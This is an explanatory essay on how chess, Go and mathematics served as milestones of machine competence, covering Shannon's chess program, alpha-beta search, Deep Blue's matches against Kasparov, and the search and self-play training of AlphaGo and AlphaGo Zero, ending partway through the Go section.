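# Chess, Go and Mathematics as Milestones of Machine Competence, and What They Say About Robotics

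## Why games and mathematics became tests of machine intelligence

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used chess, mathematics and the East Asian board game Go to measure what machines can do. All three are hard for people and have exact rules, and an observer can usually tell success from failure. Machines have since beaten the best human players at both games, and in 2026 they settled mathematical questions that specialists had long failed to answer. Some people now cite this sequence as a reason to expect rapid progress in robotics, but others doubt that it supports that conclusion.

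| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beats the leading Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaZero teaches itself several board games, chess and Go among them |
| 2024 | AI systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils |
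| 2025 | AI systems reach gold-medal standard at the same contest |
| 2026 | AI systems settle famous open conjectures in mathematics |

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against a reigning world chess champion under standard tournament time controls, according to the company's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*. Attention then moved to Go as the new grand test, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020). People were already telling the field's history as a list of conquered tasks before that match. Allen Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* describes a field that takes on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements, and lists game playing and theorem proving as two of the strands a historian could follow.

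### Why chess

The case for chess goes back to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help people build machines that could route telephone calls, translate languages, carry out symbolic mathematics or orchestrate a melody. Shannon thought chess a good place to start because its rules fix both the legal moves and the goal, because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and because its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Shannon also argued that, since people generally believe good chess takes thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

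Chess has no dice and no hidden cards. It follows that every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw, if only one could find out which. The direct way to find out is to search the *game tree*: all the sequences of legal moves that can follow from a position. A computer can search the whole tree of noughts and crosses in a moment. For chess, Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side, and 10¹²⁰ variations over a game of 40 moves each. At one variation per microsecond a machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (That was generous to the machine: the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶.)

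A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate. An *evaluation function* is a rule or network that estimates how good a position is without playing the game out. Shannon's illustration amounts to working out a total for each side and subtracting Black's from White's. Each side's total is:

200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

The first six letters count a side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letter w counts its badly placed pawns (doubled, backward or isolated), and m is the number of legal moves open to it. Suppose White is a rook ahead and two pawns behind, with one more isolated pawn than Black and ten more legal moves. The score is 5 − 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, a comfortable advantage. The king's weight is set at 200 so that nothing else can make up for losing it. Shannon offered the smallest weights as rough guesses and noted that a fuller formula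 would need many more terms.

To choose a move, the program lists its own moves and the opponent's replies to each, scores the resulting positions with the formula, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first. This procedure, called minimax, extends to any depth. It goes wrong when it scores a position in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just captured a queen looks far ahead until the opponent recaptures. Shannon therefore wanted the formula used only in positions where the captures were over.

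Plaat, who wrote a thesis on game programs, remembers wondering whether intelligence could be as simple as these two functions, which are also the core of Deep Blue.

Shannon called any process that picks a move in a given position a "strategy". The usual word today is *policy*, the rule or network that chooses the next action in a game or in a robot. Even a very bad rule, such as always playing the first legal move on the list, is a policy.

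### The inference from people to machines

Technical convenience was only part of the attraction. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a social history of computer chess, describes a game that people had long treated as the summit of human intellect and as a sign of ability in general. The pioneers of AI shared that view and made use of it. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits the words to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but they go back to the earlier paper.)

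Twenty-one years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the same connection. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but that "they will be programs of general intelligence", as moody as people and liable to prefer a conversation about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and judges that Deep Blue thoroughly disproved it. Hofstadter later responded, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, by asking what the machine's good chess could tell anyone about how people play. That is a fair question about psychology, but his guess was still wrong.

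These hopes rested on the inference that, because people who are good at chess or mathematics are usually good at other things, a machine good at them should be too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why the pattern holds for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general capacity for learning, which could also have been used to learn many other skills. The same conclusion applies to a machine only if it acquired its chess skill in a similar way. Chollet, who sees intelligence in the acquisition of skills, points out that a programmer can build the skill in directly.

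Understanding the dispute requires three terms. *Narrow competence* is skill at one task or family of tasks, without implying ability at others. Deep Blue is the standard example. It chose superb moves, but Davis observes that it could not have answered the question of whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. *General intelligence* is the ability to become competent at many different and unfamiliar tasks, as when a person moves abroad and learns the language, a new trade and the local card game. *Transfer* is the use of skill learned in one domain in another, as when a cyclist quickly learns to ride a motorcycle.

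Early researchers expected that nobody could build a machine that played championship chess without first building general intelligence. This was reasonable at the time. In a 1973 passage quoted by Chollet, Newell listed what psychologists had found in human players, including planning, search, complex perception and memory, and several varieties of learning. The researchers' mistake was to assume that a machine would need the same abilities. Roitblat (2025) explains in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that programmers instead reduced playing chess to the much simpler problem of traversing a tree, for which they already had methods.

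### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the field had wasted its opportunity with chess. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* the month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had said in 1965, "Chess is the Drosophila of artificial intelligence." Geneticists study *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, because it is simple and convenient and what they learn from it applies to other animals. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". McCarthy (1989) had already written that chess programming had taken on the characteristics of a sport and a business.

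McCarthy was thinking of particular techniques that chess programs had lost. Early programs considered only the promising moves, as human players do, but from about 1969 programmers dropped this selection because the programs sometimes threw out good moves and a fast computer could examine them all. Programmers also dropped a technique from an early Soviet program, which could set a move aside because a similar move had failed in a parallel position. Without it, later programs rejected the same bad move millions of times. People also divide a board into regions, think about each and then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where people would play almost as well as before but programs of the 1997 kind could no longer search deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programs would win through better ideas.

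Some of McCarthy's criticism was too strong. He added a footnote after learning that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in the tree. His broader criticism has held up better. Ensmenger concludes that the techniques that won tournaments drew researchers away from more general ones, and that computer chess produced little fundamental theory despite all the activity. Kasparov, looking back on his 1997 defeat after AlphaZero had appeared, was more positive and thought chess was still a "laboratory of cognition" even though people could no longer compete. His view is compatible with McCarthy's, because McCarthy objected to the focus on competition and wanted more chess research of other kinds.

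### Mathematics, and programs that learn

AI researchers took up mathematics almost as early as chess. In 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program called the Logic Theorist that searched for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of the program's proofs was more elegant than the one in the book. The three researchers tried to publish it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, but the journal declined.

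In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell stress that the program discovered proofs rather than merely checking them, which a simple algorithm could do. The difference between finding and checking matters a great deal for modern systems. A *verifier* is a procedure that reliably determines, with little computation, whether an attempt succeeded. If someone claims to have split a large number into two factors, multiplying them together verifies the claim, however long the factors took to find. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Lean accepts a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even only if each line follows from the definitions and earlier lines.

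Chess and formal proof are what Roitblat, following Simon, calls well-structured problems, in which the solver has a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves. Roitblat adds that chess is a formal game, so the weight and shape of the pieces make no difference, and two computers can play without anyone touching a board. Many everyday problems lack this structure, and a person must first decide what the problem is.

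The newer programs in the table learn much of what programmers would have had to write into Shannon's. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. Plaat describes a network that learned in 2013 to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen; the points it scored could serve as the reward. In *self-play*, a program improves by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. A beginner at noughts and crosses who played both sides and remembered which moves led to losses would be doing something similar.

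A *language model* is a network that learns to predict text, and often images, and that developers can train further for reasoning, coding or acting. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". A *simulator* is a program that computes what would follow from an action, so that people or machines can practice without acting in the real world. A flight simulator, for example, lets a pilot crash without harm. A chess simulator can be perfect because the rules determine exactly what position each move produces, but no program can compute as exactly what will happen to a wet glass in a robot's grip.

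### The kinds of evidence

How far skill in one domain extends to others is partly an empirical question, and each kind of evidence has limits. Public matches are vivid, but they consist of a few games against opponents who have had little chance to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players, but Chollet reports that lesser players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. An examination shows whether a machine's answers were right, but not how it reached them, and Roitblat argues that a method that works only for the test can earn the same mark as a general one. A machine that solves an open problem can't have copied the solution from an answer key, but the public seldom learns how many other problems the same system tried and failed to solve.

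Theoretical arguments depend on a definition of intelligence, and researchers do not agree on one. Controlled tests can isolate a single ability, but usually only with artificial tasks. The historical record of how long machines took to succeed in each domain contains very few cases, and people chose them after the machines had succeeded. Forecasts record what informed people believed at the time, which can differ from what happened, as Hofstadter's guess shows. Robot trials bear most directly on robotics, but they tend to cover a few tasks in places the developers chose, which may look quite different from a stranger's kitchen.

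## The 1997 chess match and the machine that won it

Deep Blue followed Shannon's 1950 plan, a minimax search with an evaluation function. A machine that does only this search is too slow to challenge a strong player, because the number of positions grows so quickly with depth. Decades before the match, programmers had found a way to avoid much of that growth without using any knowledge of chess.

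### How a program skips most of the tree

In an example from Plaat's textbook, the program can choose between two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The numbers are evaluations from the program's side, so the program tries to maximize them and the opponent tries to minimize them.

```
Program to move: takes the higher of A and B = 3
|
|-- Move A: opponent takes the lower reply = 3
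|     |-- reply A1: 3
|     |-- reply A2: 6
|
|-- Move B: opponent takes the lower reply = 2 at most
      |-- reply B1: 2
      |-- reply B2: CUT (never examined)
```

The program looks at A first. The opponent would answer with A1, so A is worth 3. The program then looks at B, where the first reply, B1, leads to a 2. It can stop there, because B is worth 2 at most and the program already has a move worth 3. If B2 is worth 100, the opponent will play B1, and if B2 is worth −50, B is even worse.

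This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee (3 in the example), and beta is the score to which the opponent can already limit it. Once beta is no higher than alpha, the rest of that branch cannot change the choice. The search returns the same final value as a full minimax search to the same depth.

How much work the program saves depends on which move it tries first. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine all four replies. Programs therefore search one half-move deep (a half-move is a move by one side), then two, then three, and so on. They store the best moves from each round and try them first in the next. The early rounds add very little work, because each extra half-move multiplies the amount required. According to Plaat, the first move a strong program tries is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

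The savings are enormous. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead means 35⁸ lines, or about 2.25 trillion. When the ordering is perfect, the work shrinks to roughly the square root of that number, which is 35⁴ or about 1.5 million. The exact minimum is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, about 3.0 million, because the program has to prove two things. To prove that its chosen move is worth at least 3, say, it needs only one good move of its own at each turn but has to check every reply. To prove that it can't get more than 3, it has to check all its own moves but needs only one good reply to each. In both proofs the number of lines multiplies by 35 at only four of the eight half-moves. (One line belongs to both proofs, hence the −1.)

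### Inside Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell started on the project as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. Their first famous machine, Deep Thought, was the first program to defeat a grandmaster in a tournament game. IBM hired them both in 1989. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) credit the finished machine's success to a combination of a chess chip, many processors working in parallel, search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

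Some of this would have been useful in other games, including alpha-beta, the division of a tree among many processors, and selective extension. Deep Blue searched further along lines that contained forcing moves, such as a check that allowed only one sensible reply. Otherwise, a search that stopped after nine moves would miss a combination that won the queen on the tenth. In an interview, Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalled that the search usually went six to eight pairs of moves deep but could reach 20 or more. Selective extension can be applied to other games, but somebody has to specify what counts as a forcing move in each one.

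Nearly everything else was specific to chess. The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips that Hsu had designed for chess alone. The processors searched the upper part of the tree and passed positions to the chips, which generated the legal moves, searched the last few half-moves and scored the results in their circuits. Together they searched an average of about 126 million positions a second. (*30 years ago* (Fischer, 2026) gives this speed for the 1996 machine, which was about half as fast as its successor.) At 126 million a second, the 2.25 trillion lines in the example above would take about five hours, and the 3.0 million that remain after perfect pruning would take a fortieth of a second.

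The evaluation function was a much longer version of Shannon's formula. The chip recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, involving features such as the safety of the king or the placing of rooks, and each pattern had a value. The team set many of these values by hand. A grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, worked on the machine full-time from August 1996. He and other grandmasters played against it to find its weaknesses, then worked out with the engineers exactly what each weakness was and whether they could correct it. Campbell said they sometimes couldn't, because part of the program was built into the chip.

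Deep Blue also had stored knowledge for the start and end of the game. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions with recommended moves. It was backed up by an "extended book", which scored moves by how they had fared in 700,000 earlier grandmaster games. In the second game of the 1996 match, the team mistakenly configured the machine to play without its opening book, but the extended book still reproduced standard opening theory up to move 13. For the endgame, Deep Blue had tables with the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces on the board. A program can build such tables for other games by working backwards from the final positions, but Deep Blue's tables can be used only for chess.

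### The two matches

| Game | 1996, Philadelphia | 1997, New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue wins, the first time a computer beats a reigning champion at tournament speed | Kasparov wins after giving up material for strong pawns |
| 2 | Kasparov wins in 73 moves | Deep Blue wins when Kasparov resigns a position he could have drawn |
| 3 | Draw | Draw, after Kasparov gives up a pawn without getting real winning chances |
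| 4 | Draw | Draw, after Kasparov misses a win |
| 5 | Kasparov wins, after Deep Blue's team has turned down a draw | Draw, with Deep Blue saving a difficult position |
| 6 | Kasparov wins, with Deep Blue's pieces stuck in a corner | Deep Blue wins in 19 moves |
| Score | Kasparov 4–2 | Deep Blue 3.5–2.5 |

Computer-chess researchers Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected Kasparov to win the rematch comfortably. After the first game, the experts seemed to be right. Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result, and he still expected one on the morning of the last game.

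The second game changed the match. By move 36 Deep Blue could win two pawns by sending its queen into Kasparov's position, and the grandmasters watching predicted that it would, as The Independent's chess column reported. Computers of that period usually took whatever material was on offer, and Kasparov was counting on Deep Blue to do the same. Taking the pawns would have let him advance a pawn of his own and make his pieces active. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and put its bishop directly in front of the pawn Kasparov needed to advance. He never got any active play and resigned nine moves later.

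Kasparov resigned just after Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square. People analysing the game on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side can't escape. His team waited to tell him until he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch the next day. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine not to overlook a draw.

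After the third game, Kasparov suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. He said that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move, and he could not understand how a machine capable of it could then miss an "easy" draw. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that he had missed the draw too. They write that the explanation was obvious to programmers. The program preferred the queen move at first, but the score for that move fell as the search went deeper, and the program spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of its usual three. It missed the draw because its search stopped a few half-moves too early.

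Later evidence supports the programmers. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, reports that the three leading chess programs of that time all chose the same exchange of pawns. One of them also found that the queen move would have been strong, as long as White followed it with the bishop move and did not take the pawns. This shows that ordinary calculation is enough to find the move, though it can't prove what happened in 1997. IBM added to the suspicion by withholding the machine's printouts during the match, but it later put the logs on its website, and nobody has produced evidence of human help.

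Kasparov lost the last game in under an hour. On his seventh move he allowed a well-known knight sacrifice that wrecked his position. Schaeffer and Plaat supposed he had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov has since said he chose the line deliberately, because he thought a computer would not give up a knight without getting something concrete for it.

Kasparov demanded another match, and IBM refused. Campbell said that the team had reached its goal and wanted to move on to other research. An IBM spokesperson, quoted by Keene (1997) in *Blue funk*, said, "We've climbed Mount Everest." Deep Blue never played another match, but it remained in operation for several years. Keene reported in October 1997 that IBM had put it to work on financial and medical data. *Lessons from Chess* (Leykekhman, 2026) repeats the common but mistaken story that IBM dismantled the machine after the match.

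### What six games can show

A match measures how well a player does against one opponent under one set of rules. By that measure, Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov in May 1997, which almost nobody had expected. Its one-point victory is weak evidence that it was stronger. If two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, a six-game match between them will end in a tie only about 23% of the time, so each player has about a 39% chance of winning it.

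Schaeffer and Plaat warmly congratulated the IBM team but did not think Deep Blue had shown itself to be the best player in the world. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also noted that IBM had paid for the match, while human challengers had to qualify by beating other grandmasters, and that a player with a different style, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov, might have given the machine more trouble. Kasparov also handicapped himself by choosing openings he seldom played, which he believed would suit a computer badly.

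Kasparov's opponent changed somewhat from game to game. *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website, describes it as a computer together with a team of programmers and chess experts who altered the machine between games. That description is partisan, but the IBM team itself said it could change the program's style during the match. This was hardly cheating, since human players also prepare with helpers overnight, but it means the result partly measures how good the team was.

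The moves of a game also reveal very little about what produced them. Kasparov took the second game as evidence of "a very human sense of danger", but the programmers attributed the play to a score that dropped as the search got deeper. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue made a strange move, reportedly because a bug kept it from settling on one and it fell back on a fail-safe. If the strongest player alive could not tell from the board how the machine was choosing its moves, spectators could not either. And the match could not show whether Deep Blue was able to do anything other than play chess.

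### Did chess need general intelligence?

Much of the press treated the match as a contest for human dignity. *Newsweek* called it "The Brain's Last Stand" on its cover, and other articles compared a machine victory to the blows Galileo and Darwin had dealt to humanity's self-image. Schaeffer and Plaat found this absurd. They described the win as a triumph of people who had mastered a complex technology to create "the illusion of intelligence", and thought it minor compared with the real-world problems AI researchers were trying to solve.

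Their view that chess does not require general intelligence became the usual one. The reasoning is hard to fault, since Deep Blue is a counterexample to the early researchers' expectation that championship chess would require it. Strong chess is therefore not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, but a machine that plays it need not be as limited as Deep Blue, since it might have acquired the skill in a different way.

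After the 1996 match, Kasparov wondered whether artificial intelligence had to copy human thinking or whether people should judge it by the result. In the first game, Deep Blue had sacrificed a pawn based purely on its calculations, and a human player would have made the same move for human reasons. If only the result counts, it's hard to deny that Deep Blue played intelligent chess. But this doesn't settle how far its intelligence extended, because two players can choose the same move without being alike in any other way.

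A better reply to the sceptics is that search is a general method. Plaat lists alpha-beta as suitable for all minimax games, and the programs he studied for chess, checkers and Othello all shared Deep Blue's basic design. Campbell drew a similar lesson from Deep Blue. He thought that human intuition and pattern recognition would complement the machine's search through millions of possibilities in many practical problems.

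This reply is right about the method but not about Deep Blue itself. To make Deep Blue play checkers, engineers could have kept the search algorithm, but they would have needed new rules, a new evaluation function, new opening and endgame knowledge and, since the old rules were etched into silicon, new chips. Programmers carried ideas from chess to other games through what they knew and published, but the machine transferred nothing. The method also works only on well-structured problems, and even there it can need a lot of help. The rules of chess supply the legal moves and their consequences, but experts had spent years developing a good way to score positions.

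### What chess engines became

Later matches settled whether humans or computers were stronger. In 2002 the new world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match against a commercial program called Deep Fritz. In 2003 Kasparov drew with a related program running on four ordinary Intel processors instead of a room full of special hardware. In 2006 Kramnik lost to a program running on a desktop computer in the last major match between a human and a machine.

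Better programming has had a lot to do with the progress of computer chess since Deep Blue. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a study in which a modern chess program running at the speed of a 1994 personal computer would still have reached Kasparov's level. Deep Blue's chips made up for programming ideas that had not yet been developed.

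One of the most important of those ideas was to have the program learn its evaluation function instead of writing it by hand. Engines of the AlphaZero type learned to evaluate positions by self-play, and in 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The network takes the location of each piece as input and outputs a score. The developers trained it on enormous numbers of positions that engines had already scored by searching. Because most moves change only two squares, the program can update its previous calculation, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. By 2024 the developers had deleted the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, the general part of Deep Blue's design, but a learned function has replaced the kind of evaluation that needed grandmasters' help.

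The best chess engines are now far stronger than any human player. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish at 3547 in July 2021, 665 points above the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. By the standard formula, a human that far behind would score about two points in a hundred games. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts the best engines at about 3600. When a reader suggested that the world champion might hold his own if he had more time, Friedel cited one expert's estimate that even with unlimited time, the champion could hope for one draw in ten games.

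## Go and the programs that taught themselves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but the methods behind Deep Blue produced only weak Go programs.

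### Why chess methods failed

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 half-moves, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the DeepMind paper that introduced AlphaGo. That makes about 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves, but this total does not by itself explain why Go was harder for computers, since no computer can search the whole chess tree either. Repeating the earlier calculation for a search eight half-moves deep gives a more useful comparison. With perfect pruning, chess requires about 3.0 million lines and Go about 7.8 billion, which would take about a minute at Deep Blue's speed.

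The harder problem was scoring the positions at the end of those lines. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but in Go all the stones are alike, and their value depends on where they stand. Whether a large group survives may depend on a fight that will last another thirty moves, or on a single stone on the far side of the board. Nobody managed to write a formula that scored such positions well. This hurt the pruning too, because a program that can't score positions well has no good way to choose which moves to try first.

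### Searching by sampling

A finished game of Go is easy to score, so programmers tried evaluating a position by playing it out to the end many times, with quick and partly random moves, and counting the wins. Each playout is called a *rollout*. Averaging rollouts was enough for superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble, but in Go it produced only weak amateur play.

In 2006 a method called Monte Carlo tree search combined rollouts with a game tree. Plaat belonged to a generation of researchers who had learned to examine every move, because one that looks harmless can hide an attack. The new method deliberately skipped some moves, yet it worked much better in Go than minimax did. Programs using it reached a strong amateur level and stayed there for years.

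The search consists of many simulations, each with four steps. AlphaGo's version works like this:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing one move at a time for each side, until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
2. Expand. It adds a new position to the tree. A neural network called the *policy network* gives every legal move there a probability, known as the move's prior.
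3. Evaluate. It estimates who will win from the new position.
4. Back up. It goes back along the path and includes the estimate in the average for every move on it.

The selection step has to balance two aims. The program should spend most of its time on moves that have done well so far, but it should also try moves that it has neglected. AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest total of

Q + 5 × P × √T / (1 + N)

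Q is the average of the results the move has led to, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. P is the move's prior, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and T is the number of times it has tried all the moves in that position together. The 5 is a constant that determines how much exploring the program does. Suppose there are three candidate moves and the search has run 100 simulations, so that √T is 10:

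| Move | Prior (P) | Visits (N) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.10 | 7 | −0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

A has the best results so far, but the program tries B next because it has visited B much less often than A. C also has a large bonus, but not large enough to make up for its poor results.

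AlphaGo evaluates the new position in two ways and takes the mean. A *value network*, a learned evaluation function, might give 0.30, while a single rollout ends in a loss, or −1. The mean is −0.35. Adding this result to B's record lowers its average from 0.10 to 0.0775. If the average had stayed at 0.10, the search would have chosen B 11 times in a row before the shrinking bonus put A ahead again. When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, which may be high only because of a few lucky results.

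### What AlphaGo learned from people

DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server. The network got the move right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). A cruder policy was right only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second instead of three thousandths of a second, so AlphaGo used it for the rollouts.

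In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network spent a day playing against earlier versions of itself and adjusting towards the moves that won. It then beat the original in more than 80% of their games. DeepMind had this stronger network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each to train the value network, which learned to predict the winner. It took only one position per game because, in an earlier attempt with whole human games, successive positions differed by a single stone and shared the same result, and the network memorised the outcomes.

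The search worked better with priors from the original network, trained on human moves, than with those from the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo also played best when it evaluated positions with both its value network and rollouts. On one machine, it had an Elo rating of 2,177 with the value network alone, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,890 with both. The best commercial program in the same test scored 1,929.

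### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, played ten games against Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games and became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, in which the players had much less time. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, but the informal ones suggest that the gap between AlphaGo and Fan was smaller than 5–0 implies.

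Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent. He had won 18 international titles, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* ranked him among the world's top three players. Go has several international titles and no single champion, although some accounts call Lee the reigning world champion. DeepMind had meanwhile enlarged the networks and retrained the value network on games AlphaGo played using its search. The program now ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips Google designed for neural networks.

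AlphaGo and Lee played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo had been fairly calm against Fan, but it started a fight early in the first game, as the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports, and won. The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players usually avoid this so early in the game because it helps the opponent secure territory along the side. DeepMind's account of the match, reproduced by History of Information, puts the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The move later proved important in AlphaGo's win.

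A program that had only copied people would hardly ever play such a move, but the search can still find it. By the formula above, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of only 0.005 after 100 simulations, but 0.16 after 100,000. Once the search tries the move, good results can lead it to try the move again. Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but he said the move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative." The move shows that AlphaGo could go beyond its human examples. But as Kasparov's experience with Deep Blue suggests, an impressive move reveals little about how a machine found it.

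AlphaGo won the third game as well, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth. DeepMind also put the chance of his 78th move being played at 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it badly and resigned at move 180. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) notes that the game resembled an earlier one, but that this time Lee avoided a key mistake he had made. Three months later Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the weakness and AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78. AlphaGo won the last game, for a final score of 4–1.

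As in Kasparov's match, the score alone is weak evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, because it would have won at least four games about 19% of the time against an equal opponent. Later results removed that doubt. In January 2017 an improved version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, and later that year AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Many experts had not expected this for another decade.

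### Removing the human help

Over the next three years, DeepMind developed a series of programs that each needed less human knowledge than the one before.

| Program | What its developers no longer supplied | Training | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | A handwritten evaluation function | About a month on 50 GPUs for the version that played Fan | 5–0 against Fan; a later version beat Lee 4–1 |
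| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, handmade features and rollouts | 3 days and 4.9 million games; a larger version took 40 days and 29 million games | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee; the larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Techniques that relied on special properties of Go | 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 13 days for Go | Beat the leading chess and shogi programs, and AlphaGo Zero |
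| MuZero (2019) | The rules, within the search | 1 million training steps for each game | Matched AlphaZero; set records on Atari games |

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and improved by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network supplies both the priors and the value. The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and this search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. Training then adjusts the network so that its priors shift toward the search's output and its value shifts toward the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

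The quantity that training reduces, leaving aside a small term that discourages extreme settings, is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the value the network predicted, and z is the result of the game, +1 or −1. For each move, p is the network's prior and π is the move's share of the search visits. Suppose that in the example above A ends with 25% of the visits, B with 70% and C with 5%, and that the player to move wins after the network predicted 0.2. The first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second, with priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, is 1.09, and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the priors matched the visit shares exactly. Training therefore raises the prior of B, lowers those of A and C, and raises the predicted value of the position, without anyone having to label the right move.

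After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs against its opponent's 48. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and eventually favored some that professionals didn't know. The "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training.

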